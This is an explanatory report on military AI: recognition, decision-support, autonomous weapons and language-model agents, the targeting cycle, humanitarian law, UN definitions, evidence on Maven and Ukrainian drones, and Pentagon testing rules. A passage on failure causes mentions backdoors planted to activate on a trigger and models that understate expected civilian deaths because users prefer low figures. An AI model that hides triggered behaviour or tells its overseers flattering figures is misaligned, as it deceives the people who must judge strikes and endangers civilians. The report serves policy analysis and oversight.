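# Readiness and accountability of AI in military and defence use

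## What do armed forces use AI for, and what could go wrong?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement. It learns from data and produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or text to meet goals that people set. Forces use it to spot vehicles in drone video, rank targets, guide weapons, write staff papers, and handle supply and personnel work. These uses vary so much that Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the debate should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. Four kinds matter most for decisions about force.

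### Four kinds of system

Recognition systems label an image or a signal, usually with a confidence score. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) uses its Maven programme to pick out objects in drone video and satellite images. The company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a face-recognition system and claims to hold 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues caution that the system's overall reliability remains unclear.

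A decision-support system gives people information, predictions or recommended actions and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces have had such software since the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand; developers now train much of it on data. The US Air Force, for example, uses Palantir's Target Workbench. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, its optional AI tools scan reports and other unstructured data for signs that a strike would endanger civilians, which staff can hardly do by hand at the speed of modern targeting. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says decision-support systems can help with nearly any recurring decision that draws on large volumes of mixed data.

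An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service with the US Navy since 1980, searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, assesses the threat, fires and checks whether it has hit, without operator input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without modern AI. Machine learning widens the range of targets such a weapon can attack. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*).

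General-purpose language models are the newest kind of military AI. They read and write text on almost any subject, and developers use them to build agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools and memory. Based on public information up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, from the US company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from China's People's Liberation Army, as being at the demonstration stage. Operational use has since begun. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Products like this combine different kinds of AI, with recognition models supplying the labels and a language model writing the summary that an officer reads.

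### The targeting cycle

Armed forces find, identify, approach, strike and assess targets in a fixed sequence called the targeting cycle. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's version, which has a slow form for targets known in advance (deliberate targeting) and a fast one for targets that turn up late (dynamic targeting). Other forces divide the sequence differently. Joint US targeting follows six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), while US Army brigades and divisions use their own shorter cycle, according to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*.

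In a hypothetical case, an army believes that its enemy stores artillery shells in a warehouse on the edge of a town, across the road from a bakery, and an intelligence officer requests a strike on the warehouse.

Much of the choice of target is made before the request. Political leaders decide which classes of target the force may pursue, and these include ammunition stores. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council makes this decision. The commander adds guidance on what to look for.

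The next step, discovery, is the one best suited to machine learning. The system processes weeks of drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio, then issues an alert that it has detected military-type trucks, with 87 per cent confidence, at the warehouse on nine nights out of fourteen. An analyst looks at the frames and decides whether to open a file.

In target development, the analyst asks a decision-support system for everything else known about the warehouse. The system returns a location, a likely function, an estimate of the warehouse's importance to enemy artillery and a list of sources that agree. If the analyst accepts this, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. Intelligence staff then check how accurate and recent the material is and whether its sources are credible. Sari considers this check harder to automate than discovery, because judging a source's credibility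 is hard to reduce to a formula.

During validation, reviewers ask whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective and whether the force's rules of engagement permit an attack. Software can help by looking for independent confirmation. The reviewers then put the warehouse on the target list, a restricted list or the no-strike list.

Planners next rank the approved targets and match each to a weapon. The system takes in the available aircraft, munitions and a map of nearby buildings, and returns strike options, each with an estimate of civilian harm. The commander chooses one, with a legal adviser available. Suppose the trucks start loading before the planned strike. The staff switch to the fast procedure and ask for options that use only aircraft already overhead, but the only bomb those aircraft carry has a wider blast. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the same development in their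 own example. The commander now has minutes to weigh losing the target against putting the bakery in greater danger.

Before releasing a weapon, the aircrew must confirm that the building in their sights is the one the commander approved. A recognition model may indicate a match, and the crew either accept it or call off the attack. After the attack, software compares before-and-after images, and an analyst decides whether to recommend a second strike.

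AI can be used at every one of these steps from discovery onward, but Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole process of selecting targets. The operator's role ranges from making the decision with information from the tool to only confirming what is on the screen.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets limits on the warehouse strike whatever software the staff use.

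Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The warehouse is a lawful target because the enemy keeps shells in it. If it goes back to storing flour, the law protects it again. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, gives a similar example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026): a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and has since returned to purely civilian use. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, so its status is much less likely to have changed by the time of the strike. That is one reason the Phalanx has raised less legal concern than a drone that searches for trucks.

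Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A decision-support system can estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but it cannot settle how many deaths destroying the target would justify, and the law provides no formula for weighing the two.

Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must take constant care to spare civilians. Verification comes first because a commander cannot weigh military advantage against civilian harm before knowing that the target is a military objective. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) applies the duty of constant care to biased targeting software.

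Autonomous weapons disrupt this order. Their user cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where (ICRC, 2026). Sari says the ICRC expects the operator to complete verification before launch, and argues that this is impossible. Verifying a target involves gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the particular object, and a drone sent to find "ammunition trucks in this valley" has no particular object until its sensors pick one out. If Sari is right, part of the verification can happen only after launch, when perhaps no person is watching, and civilian harm cannot be weighed until then. Yet the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, as ThePrint noted in its coverage of the UN talks.

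### Whether it works, who controls it, who answers for it

Public debate about military AI tends to treat three separate questions as one: whether a system works, whether people control it, and whether anyone is accountable for the result. Control here means that people can understand, direct and stop a system well enough to answer for what it does. Accountability means that someone must explain the decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences.

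Suppose the software is right about the warehouse, and the bomb destroys the shells and leaves the bakery untouched. The good outcome hides the fact that nobody controlled the strike in any useful sense. The commander had twenty seconds, saw a name and a score, and would have approved a strike on a school just as readily if the screen had shown one.

In another case, the staff have two days to study the images and question the sources, and they can cancel the attack at any moment. The recognition model has mistaken a flour merchant's lorries for army trucks, and the analysts cannot tell them apart from above either, so the system fails even though people are in control. After the bakers' families demand an inquiry, investigators may find a commander who signed the order, kept the records and faces a hearing, in which case someone is still accountable for the error. But accountability may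 be lost if no one saved what the screen displayed, the analyst relied on the software, the commander relied on the analyst, and the supplier considers its product merely advisory.

Each kind of failure has different causes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress brittleness, a sharp drop in performance outside the conditions of training. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add deliberate sabotage, in which an enemy may corrupt training data, feed false sensor readings to a system in use, or plant behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. A model may also learn the wrong goal without sabotage. For instance, it may favour easily confirmed, unimportant targets over valuable ones, or understate expected civilian deaths because its users prefer low figures. Researchers have observed these technical faults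 in experiments with leading AI models, so they are plausible in military systems, but the experiments don't show how often they occur there.

Loss of control can happen even with accurate software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also expect skills to fade when staff routinely defer to recommendations. Better accuracy would not fix that and might make it worse, since people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. For accountability, they propose naming one person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and keeping readable logs.

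### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further action by its operator. The ICRC's definition is similar, but there is still disagreement about which weapons should count. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report the complaint that the definition the United States has put to the UN is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. One influential proposal is much narrower and covers only machines that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude nearly everything now in service.

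States have debated lethal autonomous weapons in a UN group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026. Its definition covers weapons and other technical parts "operating together" if the combined system can identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect without the human operator intervening.

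A 2025 draft mentioned only selecting and engaging targets. The chair then put "identify" back, and *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records the worry that this would narrow the scope. For example, if a headquarters computer identifies the trucks and the drone only picks which one to hit, a manufacturer could say that the drone does not do all three.

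The phrase "operating together", by contrast, could widen the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' earlier draft, required a "functionally integrated" combination. That would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording means the same. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, questions this because, in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the components that find and strike a given target may change from hour to hour.

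A United Nations transcript of the session, made by speech recognition, records two further rulings by the chair. The first is that a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second is that people count as having chosen a group of targets only if they identified that specific group themselves, such as one particular formation. A drone sent against a convoy that an officer has identified would meet this requirement, but one sent against any ammunition truck it can find would not.

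Which rules apply depends on these distinctions. The ICRC calls the definition the foundation for all the provisions that follow, including requirements for realistic testing, predictable behaviour and human judgement. Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover decision-support systems. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that an earlier UN draft would not cover them either. The software that put the warehouse on the target list could therefore fall entirely outside the rules for autonomous weapons, even if everyone in the chain accepted its advice without reading it.

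There is a case for leaving decision support out of the definition. At least one human decision separates a recommendation from a strike, and SIPRI's researchers warn that adding decision support could reopen the definition and take the talks back to the start. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the human may have little left to decide, because the software has already arranged the options. They want the Pentagon to extend its directive to these systems and require legal reviews of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would drop the boundary between weapons and decision support, and apply extra oversight wherever machine learning is essential to a system and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. Their test fits the danger better, because a mislabelled flour lorry is equally at risk whether the label goes to a drone or to a hurried officer.

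The new UN wording may blur the boundary anyway. Sari observes that, read literally, it could make sensors and analytical software part of an autonomous weapon merely because they can feed it data. States might then have to put them through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires for new weapons. The same program could need a review when its output goes to a drone but not when it goes to a commander. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this.

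The agreed text also lacks two limits that the ICRC wanted, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature. The text is not binding so far, and Turkey stated for the record that it considers the definition descriptive and the text to create no new obligations. In November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia kept the treaty's member states from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

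## How mature are the systems now in use?

Whether a military AI system works depends partly on how far its development has come. Defence ministries usually express that progress as a technology readiness level, a score from one to nine on a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s for space hardware:

1. Researchers observe a basic principle.
2. They work out a possible use for it.
3. Experiments show that the idea can work.
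4. Components work together in a laboratory.
5. Components work together in realistic surroundings.
6. A prototype works in realistic surroundings.
7. A prototype works where the real system will have to operate.
8. The finished system passes its tests.
9. The finished system succeeds in real missions.

The scale suits things that stay the same. If a heat shield survives re-entry, an identical shield should survive the next one. A model trained on data offers no such assurance, because it can be brittle. The software that spotted trucks at the warehouse could earn level nine in a summer campaign and fail once snow covers the roads. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, similarly contrasts ordinary software, which follows fixed instructions, with AI, which needs continuous monitoring to confirm that it still performs as intended.

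A model trained on varied data may still perform poorly in places where it was not tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model that learns from many landscapes, but its developers repeatedly test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. These adjustments fit the model to Europe, so it may do badly in the tropics even though its training data included them.

Updates also make a system's maturity harder to judge. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) reports that Ukraine's developers have released changes to Delta, the army's battlefield information system, within days while units were fighting. That speed is a real strength in war, but one version's record does not automatically apply to the next. The "success" that level nine requires is also hard to establish for a recognition system, because the records don't show a truck that the software missed and may wrongly count a burnt-out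 flour lorry as a hit.

### Working, ready and merely fielded

Technical maturity, which the scale is meant to measure, means that a system does its job under stated conditions. Operational maturity covers trained users, current data, computing power, repairs, and procedures for network failures. Deployment means only that people have the system and use it.

A system can be technically mature before its operators are ready to use it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Kreps attributes the misreading to poor preparation for degraded conditions, and sees the same risk when armies field AI faster than they can train people to use it. India, for example, deployed its Akashteer air-defence system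 in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, assesses two kinds of maturity separately: a system is "effective" if a unit can carry out its missions with it, and "suitable" if it is reliable, available, safe and supported by adequate training. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), only 4 of the 11 systems it could judge for effectiveness that year were effective, and only 3 of the 13 it could judge for suitability were suitable. Over the previous nine years, 53 per cent were effective and 48 per cent were suitable. DOT&E judges few systems each year, and most of those listed are conventional equipment, but the results are a reason not to assume that a finished product is ready for use.

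### The Maven Smart System

Maven is the best-documented military AI system, and the name covers two things. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, produces the recognition models. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is a decision-support system that displays the models' detections alongside much other information. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

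A yellow box on the screen marks a possible target. The user can check the label, see which aircraft and other weapons are nearby, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand. Language models now also write summaries, answer typed questions and draft courses of action.

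Maven's deployment has been very fast. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. All US combatant commands use it, and the Pentagon has extended it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

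The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, was Maven's largest test. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. Daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. When asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the conflict.

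Published accuracy figures are few and old. In December 2017, a week into its first combat trials, Maven's algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In later tests, which became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its success rate was lower outside the deserts that dominated its training data. The two results don't establish a trend, because the tasks may have differed.

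The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the recognition models, makes a stronger claim. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists raising accuracy to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives Maven has helped commands achieve. It gives no figures and does not describe the images, conditions or analysts in the comparison. The claim may well be true, given how much image recognition has improved, but outsiders cannot check it.

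Even a model with a good accuracy figure can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. A model that finds 90 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will raise 585 alerts, 495 of them false. For the people on the road, the figure that matters is the share of alerts that are wrong, which the Pentagon has not published for Maven.

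Detecting a vehicle is also easier than knowing who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly and people drew the wrong conclusion about who was in it.

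The evidence on productivity is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS, which cites this result, also says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence covers only speed and staffing. Kreps cautions that exercises in general can overstate readiness when they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy.

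Independent evidence is missing as well. DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025 has no entry for Maven. This may be because the deputy defence secretary did not order that Maven become a formal acquisition programme until March 2026. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley told a technology conference that his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but the results are not public.

Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting the supply data it would need for a war of 90 or 180 days. He has also named computing power as his biggest fear. Maven's language functions depended on one company's model, Anthropic's Claude. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that it could not easily bring another model into use. Maven is widely deployed and fast, but there are gaps in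 its upkeep and the public does not know its error rate.

### What 13,000 strikes can and cannot prove

Supporters often treat the strike count as a result in itself. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations called the 13,000 strikes a demonstration of how useful these systems are to a modern military. The count is evidence that the software held up under heavy use and that staff could process a very large number of targets. A system that crashed constantly or that officers refused to use could not have supported that pace.

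It is harder to say how much of the pace came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Both can be right only if they use different baselines. The number of aircraft and missiles within reach also limits any total, and planners had probably studied many of the targets for years. Isolating Maven's contribution would require knowing how many targets the software proposed first and what staff would have found without it.

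The units are also inconsistent. Officials refer to 13,000 targets and commentators to 13,000 strikes, although one target can take several strikes. The average is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total, so the campaign did not sustain its opening pace.

Most importantly, the count does not show how many targets were wrong. It would be the same whether 1 per cent of them (130) or 10 per cent (1,300) were mistakes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* breaks part of the total down into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities, including the school in Minab. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026)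 reports that a missile killed at least 168 people there on the first day.

Civilian harm would be a better measure, though it is hard to link to the software. Shabibi found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced there in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. This weakens confident claims that AI makes strikes less harmful to civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes used it and the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia that same year.

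A high count also does not mean that a campaign is succeeding. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran was still attacking US forces in the region nine months after the first strikes. That is a failure of strategy more than of software, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed.

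### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers by the video. The radio link often fails on the final approach, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind trees or buildings. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software locks on to its shape and steers the drone to it even if the link breaks.

The best-known estimate, from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, is that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It does not come from a published trial with a known number of launches. Manufacturers and the Ukrainian government are best placed to supply such figures, but both have an interest in high ones, because manufacturers want orders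 and the government wants foreign money for its drone industry.

The lower figure can be partly checked against other reporting. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent is about twice Bondar's starting point. Their work drew on contact with Ukrainian units, which had little reason to understate their own success. If they are right and the 70 to 80 per cent figure for guided drones holds, guidance makes a drone roughly two to four times as likely to reach its target. That is still a large gain for a cheap addition, and some improvement is to be expected given jamming.

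These figures measure only tracking, where a person has already chosen the target and the software has to hold on to it. They don't cover drones that find targets for themselves, as Russia's Lancet reportedly can. For those drones, the important figure is how often they pick the wrong vehicle, and neither side has an incentive to publish it. Kreps notes that Ukraine took AI-assisted drone coordination from prototype to combat within a single campaign, Operation Spider's Web. That speed is impressive as engineering, but it leaves little time to find out how the software behaves in other conditions.

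Terminal guidance to a target that a pilot has marked looks technically mature, at least against the jamming and terrain of this war. Autonomous target selection is also in use on the battlefield, but there is less public evidence that it is mature.

### Autonomous aircraft and vessels

Larger machines are further behind. The US Air Force wants drone "wingmen" that fly alongside crewed fighters. One candidate, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, was making test flights in California in August 2025, and in June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and its competitor Anduril contracts to build the first of these aircraft, Defense One reported. This is a move from a flying prototype towards a finished product on the readiness scale, but it is little evidence of how the aircraft would perform in combat, since flying a route and keeping formation are much easier than fighting an enemy who jams and deceives.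 DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has no entry for the wingmen, so there is no independent assessment of them yet.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat had stalled unexpectedly during a US Navy test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another company's boat ran into it. A single accident proves little about either design, and trials are meant to find faults. But avoiding a stationary boat is a basic task, and the Navy wants such boats to operate in groups.

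In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Within months, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges. When the deadline came, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group under US Special Operations Command. Replicator got some systems to units faster than normal purchasing would have, but it fell far short of its target.

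The next attempt is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026 to unite the services' scattered drone efforts. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. It also calls for directions to the services on career fields for robotics by early December 2026. The US military is only now defining the jobs of the people who will run its robots, so it is at an early stage of operational maturity, however good the robots are.

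### Language models and agents

Language models reached military users quickly but unevenly. The Pentagon claimed a 1,775 per cent rise in AI use, but Rogelberg (2026) found in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of Pentagon employees used the technology and that the quality of the resulting work was unclear.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of material published by Breaking Defense, reports that planning teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. Comparing against control groups is the right design, and measuring quality as well as speed makes this stronger evidence than most of what exists on Maven. But the summary attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization" and doesn't give the number of teams. It also promotes an e-book from Scale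 AI, which sells military AI. The result is plausible, but a buyer should ask to see the study.

The US military plans to use AI agents for much more than speeding up paperwork. The US Army's cyber command has "mapped out" an entire team of agents that would protect networks, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). For targeting, the main effort is Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 with Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the agents will not select or strike targets on their own. Stanley described the programme at its launch as "warfighting AI at operational scale". In the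 announcement, the department promises rigorous testing during development and fielding but gives no test results.

Some people doubt what agents can do and whether anyone can keep track of them. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it will make up answers to tasks that are too complex for it. This limit applies to a single short reply, but it is a weaker objection to agents, which can work through many steps and pass calculations to ordinary software.

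Oversight looks like a more serious problem. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Washington Technology that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents. The official said that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is one person's view, but GAO considered this same monitoring necessary for AI in 2022.

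Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. The others include Swarm Forge, which tries out new ways of fighting with AI, and GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial language models. The Department of War promised each project a single accountable leader and an aggressive timeline when it announced the strategy in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The first demonstrations were due in July. Kane and Chaudhry reported on 18 August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

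Late demonstrations are common in defence procurement and do not mean that the technology has failed. Some of it is already in use, since US forces ran Claude through Maven during the war. But the missed deadline removed an early chance to see whether the projects worked in near-operational conditions. Until such evidence appears, targeting agents are among the least proven systems that armed forces are adopting, even though the models behind them may be the most capable.

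### The public evidence compared

| Kind of system | Where it is in use | Evidence of performance | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | US operations since 2017, through Maven | About 80 per cent accuracy in the first combat trials; later about 60 per cent against analysts' 84; NGA claims human level or better, without figures | Current rates of misses and false alarms, by terrain and weather |
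| Decision support | All US combatant commands; over 100,000 Maven users | About 20 staff matched a cell of more than 2,000 in exercises, according to CSIS; 13,000 targets in 38 days | How many targets the software proposed, and how many were wrong |
| AI-guided drones | Both sides in Ukraine | Bondar's estimate of 70 to 80 per cent hits with guidance, against 10 to 20 without | Launch records behind the estimate; how often drones that select targets choose wrongly |
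| Autonomous aircraft and vessels | Mostly trials; first US contracts to build drone wingmen in June 2026 | Test flights; a collision between boats in a 2025 Navy test | Results in combat-like conditions; how often people had to step in |
| Language models and agents | Maven, staff work and planning; Agent Network since June 2026 | Mission analysis 36 per cent faster, from a tester that *Media Monitor* does not name | The study behind that figure; error rates in targeting; results from the pace-setting projects |

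## How are these systems tested, and what can a test prove?

Test and evaluation should produce most of the figures that the public lacks. Testers gather evidence about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge that evidence against stated criteria. The Pentagon has published detailed rules for testing and evaluating AI, and the truck-spotting software from the warehouse case can illustrate how they work.

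### From requirement to service

Testers need a requirement they can measure, such as "find nine in ten military trucks in daylight drone video, with no more than one false alarm an hour", rather than just "find enemy trucks". Even then, someone must decide what counts as a military truck. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) urges programmes to involve testers when they write requirements, so that they don't order a system that can't be tested in practice. Directive 3000.09 adds a review for autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Reviewers must confirm that the design lets commanders exercise judgement and that the test plan covers realistic conditions and possible enemy interference.

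Testers then examine the model on its own, using images whose contents they already know. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers train the model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third set with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which shares no items with the others and includes situations unlike those in the training data. They keep it secret because a developer who has seen the test data can easily build a model that does well on that data but poorly on most other data.

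In the integration test, engineers put the model into the complete system, with its cameras, maps, radio links and computers. New faults can appear. For example, engineers may have to compress the model to fit a drone's small computer, and the compressed version may behave differently. Contractors and the government share this developmental testing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), it gives feedback on a design before production or deployment.

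The government alone runs the operational test, in which real users work with the system in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. Testers measure how often the system does its task correctly, whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they notice when it misbehaves. For the warehouse software, testers would record which alerts analysts accept when working at the pace of a real operation. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to learn how much workload, fatigue and frustration a system causes.

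Good test results alone do not put a system into service. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) explains that an authority outside the test organisation typically makes that decision, also weighing military need, cost and schedule. An autonomous weapon needs a second review under Directive 3000.09. Its developers must show, among other things, that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

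Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers keep checking for data drift once units have the software. Data drift is a growing difference between the data the software receives and the data it was trained on. Testers also support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if performance drops.

As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It therefore has no procedures for the language models in Maven or the agents in Agent Network. The Department of Defense planned to extend the manual once test methods had matured. Two months later, officials wrote in the department's guidebook that testing of generative AI was "still in its infancy".

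### The assurance case

Testers build an assurance case to explain why a system should be trusted, because test reports alone do not. It consists of claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), Pentagon officials describe an assurance case as a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of situations.

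For the warehouse software, the claim might be that in dry weather in this region, at most one truck alert in five is wrong. The evidence would be trial results, and the argument would be the reasons for thinking that the roads, trucks and analysts in the trial resemble those involved when the software is in service.

A claim about a system needs evidence, and test data are useful only if people know which claim they are meant to support. The argument connecting the two is the easiest part to forget, because a project with an ambitious claim and many results can look thoroughly tested without it. If a system is tested on a desert range but will be used at a warehouse in a wet northern town, the results may be accurate, yet the commander may learn very little from them about how it will perform there.

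The US armed services also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, gives the example of software that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would have to start from scratch and would not even be required to read the Air Force's case for certifying it. Some retesting is sensible because ships differ from aircraft, but the two services have little reason to demand different sample sizes or statistical methods when the risk is the same. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team, which is due to deliver a common framework by June 2027.

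### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an army wants to show that its software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the chance of failure in one use is p, the chance of success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the uses are independent.

Now imagine software that just breaks the requirement, with p equal to 0.001. The tester wants a run of successes so long that such software would manage it only 5 per cent of the time:

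0.999^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Testers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that software that fails once in 1,000 uses, or more often, would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the software has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

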